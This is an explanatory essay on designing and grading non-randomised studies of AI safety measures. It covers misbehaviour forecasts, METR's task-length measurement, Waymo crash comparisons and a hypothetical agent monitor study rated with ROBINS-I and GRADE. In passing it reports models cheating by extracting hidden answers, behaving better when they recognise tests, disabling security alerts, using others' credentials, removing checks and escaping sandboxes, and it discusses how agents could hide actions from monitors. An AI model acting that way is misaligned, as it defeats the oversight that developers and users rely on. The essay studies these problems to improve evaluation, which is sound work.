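(Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.)

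The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It missed a rise of similar size in emotional reliance, and its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Over three releases, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the drug trials, a high correlation is compatible with large errors. Part of the correlation arises because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism.

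When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 large changes used to compare the methods, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly and the usual test seven. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a direction.

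A forecaster could also assume that rates of misbehaviour will not change. The simulation's forecast was better than this for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the result did not support the researchers' main hypothesis. The score gives more weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded. Its forecast was better for eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, which is when developers most need a forecast.

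The timing of the forecasts matters, as it does for emulations of trials whose results are already known. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes led them to find two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting these weakened the evidence that the simulation beat the usual test, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the researchers say that nobody should treat the second figure as confirmation. The forecasts from before the release did not significantly beat either rival.

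By replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the team traced the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The rates should have matched those in real use, but for some categories they were far off. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the main difficulty in making such a copy. A model that searches the web or edits files needs responses to its actions, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. In a separate experiment with coding tasks, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. When it had enough information about the original session, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance.

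Replaying the same conversations through both versions of a system removes differences in who is using them, which is a great advantage when judging a safety measure. But the simulation covers only the next reply, so it can't show how people would adapt. It will also usually miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. And because the same graders produced the forecast and the outcome, the two can agree even if the graders are wrong.

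Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the weekly variation. Still, someone comparing the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model. The threefold to fivefold falls that OpenAI reported in October are harder to attribute to drift.

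### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Simple clues, such as exam-style questions, often revealed the tests.

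Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether models scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of test recognition, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

This matters for safety measures because retraining might teach a model to behave well only in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations. After retraining, it misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests, but still in 10% of the others. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 1.1%. In real use, where it misclassifies about 5% of conversations as tests, the rate falls only to 9.6%. The comparison is fair because both versions answered the same prompts, but the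 effect it estimates is almost absent in real use.

### Three answers from the same runs

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated.

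| How METR treats cheating | Task length, in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Drops those runs | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated selects runs by something that happened after they began, so it isn't a neutral compromise. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success estimates what it can achieve by any means. Someone worried about an AI system that breaks rules may care more about the second estimate.

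The choice of rule could reverse a safety measure's apparent effect. In an invented example, a monitor discourages cheating over 100 runs.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 40 | 50 |
| Cheating | 30 | 5 |
| Failures | 30 | 45 |
| Success rate if cheating counts as failure | 40% | 50% |
| Success rate if researchers drop cheating runs | 57% | 53% |
| Success rate if cheating counts as success | 70% | 55% |

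The monitor appears to make the model more capable, slightly less capable or much less capable, depending on the rule researchers use. Researchers who haven't chosen a rule in advance can pick whichever result they like.

Counting cheating as failure, or dropping those runs, also requires someone to notice the cheating. METR takes some comfort from the fact that this model's misbehaviour was easy to see, and would worry if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it. A safety measure that teaches concealment would produce the same figures as one that works. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

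### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have a longer record than any of these cases, and researchers have spent years working out how to compare them with human drivers. These studies compare a whole AI system with people, so they don't isolate the effect of any one safety measure, but they have the same difficulties with unequal arms.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

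In its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The arms were very unequal. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion, according to Collision Repair Mag. Nearly all the uncertainty from chance comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 60% and 75%.

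The overall figure also combines very different results across cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because human drivers, at their overall rate, would have only about two crashes in the 555,000 miles Waymo drove there.

Some miles are more dangerous than others. The institute left out motorways because Waymo's cars did not use them during the study. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, point out that people crash more at night, especially at weekends. If taxis do more of their driving at night than private cars do, a comparison that ignores the hour makes the taxis look less safe than they are. The crashes and the miles must also come from the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public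 Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

Crash reporting differs even more between automated and human-driven cars. American regulators require companies to report automated cars' crashes that are much less serious than those people call the police about, so researchers have to decide which of Waymo's crashes would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to do this from the companies' written descriptions. Of 512 crashes where the report form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

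The institute also relied on descriptions. If it missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true reduction would be 37% rather than 68%. The difference would disappear only if it missed more than two thirds. People also don't report every crash they should, which biases the estimate in the other direction. If the police hear about only half of those crashes, the reduction would be 84%.

Jang compared the mix of crashes rather than the rate, which avoids the need for mileage data, and showed how much the results can depend on the definition of a serious crash. Towing a car away is a common sign of a serious crash, but companies also tow barely damaged driverless cars that can't resume driving. When any tow counted as serious, sideswipes between cars going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted,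 the ratio was 0.34. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones under every definition he tried.

Injury figures are also hard to compare because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody in them. In Jang's data on more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 65.6% of those involving human drivers and 28.1% of those involving driverless cars. The driverless figure rises to 43.8% when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Whether this is a bias depends on the estimand, because an empty car does hurt fewer people when it crashes, but that isn't evidence of better driving.

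Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Liability claims have their own bias. They mostly reflect crashes for which someone blames the insured driver, so a car that is usually hit by others will have a better record on claims than on crashes. But incomplete police records can't explain these results, so it is hard to attribute all of Waymo's advantage to reporting.

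## How could a non-randomised study of an AI safety measure be designed and graded?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a developer sells an agent that works on customers' files but occasionally deletes data or exposes a password. The developer builds a monitor, a second model that reads each session as it happens and pauses it if an action looks harmful, so an employee can check. OpenAI monitors its own models in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect the models' activity and pass concerns to automated investigators, and that staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

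The hypothetical developer has too few reviewers to cover every customer at once, so it gives the monitor to its high-risk accounts on 1 March and to the others on 1 May. The table describes the trial the developer would have liked to run and how it could imitate that trial.

| Component | Trial it would have run | Imitation with its records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible accounts | High-risk accounts active in January and February | The same, plus lower-risk accounts to show the trend |
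| Strategies | Monitor on, or existing safeguards only | The same, using the dates in the logs |
| Assignment | At random | By risk: high-risk accounts first |
| Time zero | 1 March | 1 March |
| Outcome | Completed harmful actions per 100,000 sessions | The same, from the company's incident records |
| Follow-up | Eight weeks | The same, ending before the others get the monitor |
| Causal contrast | Difference in harm if all high-risk accounts had the monitor or none did | The same |
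| Analysis | Compare the two arms | Difference-in-differences |

The lower-risk accounts would not be eligible for the trial. They are included only to show how harm would have changed without the monitor, so the result applies to high-risk accounts and may not hold for the rest. The result also depends on parallel trends, because every high-risk account got the monitor on the same day.

Two problems found in studies of surgery don't arise here. The developer's schedule decides each account's group, and nothing the customer does later can change it, so there is no immortal time. Customers also can't decline the monitor, which rules out the kind of crossover that undermined SPORT.

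Cashin and colleagues ask researchers who compare a treatment with "usual care" to describe that care. Here the developer would list the filters, permission settings and agent version that the late group had. The Cashin checklist is only a partial guide for a staggered rollout that relies on trends, because it covers studies that adjust for differences at the start to imitate a trial that randomises individuals to parallel groups.

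The developer could easily turn the study into a randomised trial by delaying the monitor for some randomly chosen high-risk accounts. Suppose, though, that it decides to protect all high-risk accounts at once.

### Better detection can hide a benefit

Recorded harms fall from 40 to 22 per 100,000 sessions in the early group and from 30 to 24 in the late group. Subtracting the late group's change from the early group's gives −18 − (−6) = −12. If each group runs a million sessions in each period, the 95% interval is about −19 to −5, so the monitor seems to prevent some harm.

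But the monitor also changes the share of harms the company detects. Suppose the company used to detect half of all harms, and the monitor raises this to 80% in the early group only.

| Harms per 100,000 sessions | Early, before | Early, after | Late, before | Late, after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 40 | 22 | 30 | 24 | −12 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | |
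| True | 80 | 27.5 | 60 | 48 | −40.5 |

Better detection hid most of the benefit. Without the monitor, the early group's true rate would have fallen by 12 points to 68, the same drop as in the late group. The monitor would have had to reduce that rate from 68 to below 42.5 for the incident records to show any benefit.

The same records are also consistent with a monitor that prevented no harm. If the true rate stayed at 68 and detection fell from 50% to 32%, the company would record 22 harms. Detection could fall if the agent learned to hide its actions or interfered with the alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to include monitoring notifications.

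The developer therefore needs to audit outcomes independently of the monitor. One way is to draw sessions at random from both groups in both periods, remove every trace of the monitor's alerts, and have the same graders judge them by the same written rules. Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their graders' instructions in advance and applied them to a uniform sample of real conversations.

An audit that misses the same share of harms in every arm still gives the right proportional reduction. If the true number of harms fell from 68 to 27.5, an audit that found 90% of them would give a difference of about −36 instead of −40.5, but the reduction would still be 60%. The proportional reduction can be wrong if the graders and the monitor miss the same kinds of harm. Suppose 17 of the 68 harms are of a subtle kind that neither can detect, and the monitor prevents 40.5 of the other 51. The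 graders would see a fall from 51 to 10.5 and report a 79% reduction instead of the true 60%.

Auditing takes a lot of sessions. With 100,000 sessions from each group in each period, and graders who find every harm, the interval around −40.5 runs from −69 to −12. People can't read 400,000 sessions, so an automated grader would have to screen them first, and people would then check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

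Paused sessions need a separate rule because, as OpenAI points out, blocking an action limits what a developer can learn about how the model would have behaved. The main outcome should be harm that actually happened, but the developer could also let some paused sessions continue in an isolated copy of the customer's files to see how many of the pauses prevented harm.

Harms per session can mislead as well. If the monitor prevents no harm but annoys customers so much that they run a fifth fewer harmless sessions, the rate rises from 80 to 100 harms per 100,000 sessions. The developer should also report harms per account for all accounts eligible on 1 March, including any that have since closed.

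### Bad months, new models and customers who move

The developer probably labelled some accounts high-risk because they had just had a bad month. Suppose the early group's usual recorded rate is 34, and its rate of 40 in January and February was partly due to chance. Without the monitor, the rate would have dropped back to 34 and then fallen by another 6 points, as the late group's did, to 28. In that case, the monitor accounts for only 6 of the 12 points in the recorded comparison. To avoid this problem, the developer could choose accounts by their records from the autumn and use January and February only as the baseline.

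The developer should also decide, before it sees the outcomes, whether to assume parallel trends in points or in proportions. The late group's recorded rate fell by 6 points, or a fifth. If the early group's rate would also have fallen by a fifth without the monitor, the monitor's apparent effect is −10 points instead of −12.

The developer may also update the agent during the study. Even an update that reaches both groups on the same day can cause this error. If it prevented a quarter of all harms, true rates would fall from 80 to 60 in one group and from 60 to 45 in the other, and difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the 5-point difference to the monitor. If the developer can't postpone the update, it should log which version ran each session and analyse the versions separately.

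A customer who uses the agent to steal data may respond to the monitor by switching to an account in the late group. If the two groups run equal numbers of sessions and such switching moves 10 harms per 100,000 sessions, the early group's rate falls by 10 and the late group's rises by 10. Total harm is unchanged, but the estimated benefit grows by 20 points, so about half of the −40.5 would be displacement.

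This is an example of interference, which occurs when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Interference can also hide part of the monitor's benefit. If its alerts lead engineers to fix a flaw in the agent for everyone, harm falls in the late group too, and the comparison doesn't count that reduction. The developer can reduce interference by keeping linked accounts, such as those of one company, in the same group. The developer should also track total harm across both groups and the number of new accounts, since a customer who leaves the early group may open a new account rather than move to an existing one.

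Users who stay may learn what sets off the monitor. If it prevents 60 harms per 100,000 sessions in its first week and 20 in its eighth, the average of about 40 is a poor forecast for the summer, so the developer should report the effect week by week. The agent can also adapt if the developer uses the monitor's verdicts to train later versions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines advise against a related practice, letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to evade monitors that read it.

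Shared causes also make the results less certain than the number of sessions suggests. One consultancy might run the same faulty script for 30 clients, and the resulting 30 harms would tell the developer little more than one. If each organisation contributes m sessions, and the correlation between sessions in the same organisation is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 200 sessions per organisation and a correlation of only 0.01 between sessions from the same organisation, the design effect is about 3, so the audit's interval would become 1.7 times as wide and include zero. Auditing a few sessions from each of many organisations would reduce this widening.

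### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the worst harm, such as an agent attacking another company's computers, never appears in 100,000 audited sessions. If sessions are independent and the harm has probability p in each, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on p. For any large number n of independent sessions without the harm, the bound is about 3/n.

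Williams and colleagues set a similar limit when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour. Their prediction covered only behaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic.

A bound of 3 attacks per 100,000 sessions may not be reassuring, because it allows up to 300 attacks a week on a service with 10 million weekly sessions. If the audit finds only half of the attacks, the bound doubles, and the correlation within organisations described above would triple it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer's warning that some failures may be too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to happen in deployment.

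A study that finds no attacks in either group also cannot show whether the monitor prevents them. A randomised study would need about 24 million sessions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from two attacks per million sessions to one.

The developer could count a more common warning sign instead, such as attempts to read a password file without permission. This works only if whatever reduces the warning sign also reduces the attacks. The developer could also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI uses "auditor agents", which repeatedly alter a task to find conditions in which a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Such a search can show that a failure is possible and whether the monitor would catch it, but not how often customers will encounter it.

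### Will the result hold for the next model?

Developers replace models so often that a study may describe a product nobody uses any more. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out when we can still learn about one version from a randomised trial of another. They consider tools that advise people, such as software that alerts doctors to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

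In their model, a patient's outcome depends on the patient, the software's recommendation, and the software's general performance, which matters because doctors ignore a tool that is often wrong. If the new version gives a patient the same advice as a version in the trial, the trial contains relevant outcomes. If it gives advice that no similar patient received, researchers can only calculate worst-case limits on the outcome.

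The same reasoning applies to a new version of the monitor. Suppose the old one paused sessions with a risk score above 80, and the new one will pause those above 70. Of the 27.5 harms per 100,000 that remained, 10 came from sessions scoring between 70 and 80. Nobody has seen what happens when the monitor pauses such a session. If we assume that a pause never causes harm, and that reviewers handle the other alerts as before, the new rate will be between 17.5 and 27.5 per 100,000. If the extra alerts are mostly false, reviewers may start to dismiss all alerts, and the rate could rise above 27.5.

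Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same advice, a better-performing version never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that when the software takes no action, people behave as they would without it. The second assumption could easily fail here, since staff may stop looking closely at sessions the monitor has let through. A trial of at least two versions that perform differently can expose such failures, because it contains cases where both versions did the same thing. If outcomes in those cases were worse under the better version, the first assumption is false.

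A new agent is harder to account for than a new monitor, because the sessions change. Suppose the monitor stops 80% of password thefts and 20% of file deletions. If the old agent's harms were half thefts and half deletions, the monitor stopped 50% of them. If only a fifth of the new agent's harms are thefts and the rest are deletions, it will stop 32%. The developer can reweight the old results this way only for kinds of harm that the old agent produced.

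OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods. OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests, further alignment work, monitoring of whole sessions and more control for users. Introducing these changes together was sensible, but it makes the monitoring's effect hard to isolate.

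### What grade would the study get?

These illustrative ratings use the six domains of ROBINS-I. They assume that the developer wrote its analysis plan in advance and kept most of its logs.

| Domain | Recorded harms (−12) | Audited harms (−40.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Serious | Serious |
| Classification of interventions | Low | Low |
| Selection of participants | Low | Low |
| Missing data | Moderate | Moderate |
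| Measurement of the outcome | Critical | Moderate |
| Selection of the reported result | Low | Low |
| Overall | Critical | Serious |

The recorded figure is biased because the monitor partly determines which harms are counted. The audit corrects most of this bias, but graders may still guess that a session that stops abruptly had the monitor. Confounding remains serious because every high-risk account had the monitor.

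Under GRADE, the audited result would be rated low certainty, whether reviewers started at high and subtracted two levels for serious risk of bias or started at low and found no further problems. The monitor reduces harm to 0.40 times the expected rate, which would count as a large effect, but reviewers shouldn't raise the grade for it while regression to the mean and displacement could explain part of the result. As evidence of how well the monitor will work on the next agent, the result is also indirect, so certainty drops to very low.

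The medical criteria fit some features of this study badly. None of the six domains covers interference, so a careful assessor could answer every question and miss displacement, although reviewers could note it under another heading. The confounding questions also suit difference-in-differences poorly, because that method allows the groups to differ as long as the difference would have stayed constant without the intervention.

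GRADE works best when an intervention stays the same while studies of it accumulate. Hip operations change slowly, but a developer may have replaced both the agent and the monitor before anyone can repeat the study. Unpublished results are also harder to detect. Medical reviewers can search trial registries for missing studies, whereas a developer may hold all the data on its monitor and could run ten analyses without outsiders knowing.

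A grade based on last month's behaviour can go out of date even if the software hasn't changed, because a thief who uses an AI agent will try to get past the monitor. Patients, by contrast, don't usually try to defeat their treatment, although bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has called for international standards that would include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to develop best practice with companies first. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says this best practice could later inform formal standards, and that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements.

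Some developers have turned to safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

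GRADE is a way to rate how certain we can be about an effect, while a safety case is used to judge whether the whole system is safe enough. The same data can lead to different conclusions on the two questions. Suppose the developer has promised to keep harm below 30 per 100,000 sessions, and the audit finds harm in 28 of 100,000 monitored sessions. Even if chance is the only source of error, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 40 per 100,000. The study gives some reason to think the monitor helps, but it doesn't show that the agent meets its target.

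A safety case can also use evidence that has no obvious place in GRADE, such as a demonstration that an agent can't reach the internet, and it can combine several safeguards. If an agent escapes its sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in five, one attempt in 500 succeeds undetected, assuming the two failures are independent. If the agents skilled enough to escape can also fool the monitor four times out of five, the figure is one in 125.

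In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains how safety engineers normally build such an argument. They define the boundaries of the system they are responsible for, state the conditions in which it will operate, and keep gathering evidence until the system is retired. Stating the conditions resembles writing a trial's eligibility criteria, and gathering evidence continuously suits software that changes every month. But Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from intended use rather than from adversaries. A safety case for this monitor would have to consider adversaries, since some high-risk customers may be adversarial.

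The biggest weakness of a safety case is that the person asked to make it has a reason to overlook evidence that the system is unsafe. Clymer describes this as a risk of motivated reasoning in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, but still values the exercise because it makes researchers think more clearly. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that commercial pressure will turn safety cases into a stamp of approval.

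Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. However, all of these managers work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement-learning training, so they wouldn't apply to a monitor on customers' sessions. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before each stage from research to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

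Outside assessors could make up for some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November to complement its safety cases. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In the monitor study, an outsider would be most useful for drawing the audit sample and holding the analysis plan, because the developer could most easily influence the result at those steps.

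### Acting before the evidence is strong

To decide whether to give the monitor to the late group before it has better evidence, the developer can estimate how much harm waiting would allow. Suppose it thinks the monitor is equally likely to prevent 40 harms per 100,000 sessions or none. If the late group runs a million sessions in eight weeks, waiting that long would allow 200 preventable harms on average. The developer can also switch the monitor off later if it performs poorly.

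Companies and campaigners make the same argument on a larger scale. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

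Acting early also has drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, and that its stricter security has delayed research. If the imaginary monitor wrongly pauses one session in 200, it will interrupt customers 5,000 times in those eight weeks, or 25 times for each harm it is expected to prevent. A useless monitor could also do damage if the developer trusts it and relaxes other safeguards. Once every account has the monitor, the developer loses its comparison group and may never find out that the monitor doesn't work.

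Low-certainty evidence that a monitor helps may justify switching it on, but it would be a poor reason to release a more dangerous agent and rely on the monitor to contain it. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept in principle that such a release needs better evidence. According to InfoCom, they have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit.

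The developer can often protect every customer and still run a randomised test. It could give the monitor to every account immediately and randomise organisations between a stricter and a looser alert threshold. This would fairly test whether the stricter threshold prevents enough extra harm to justify its extra interruptions.
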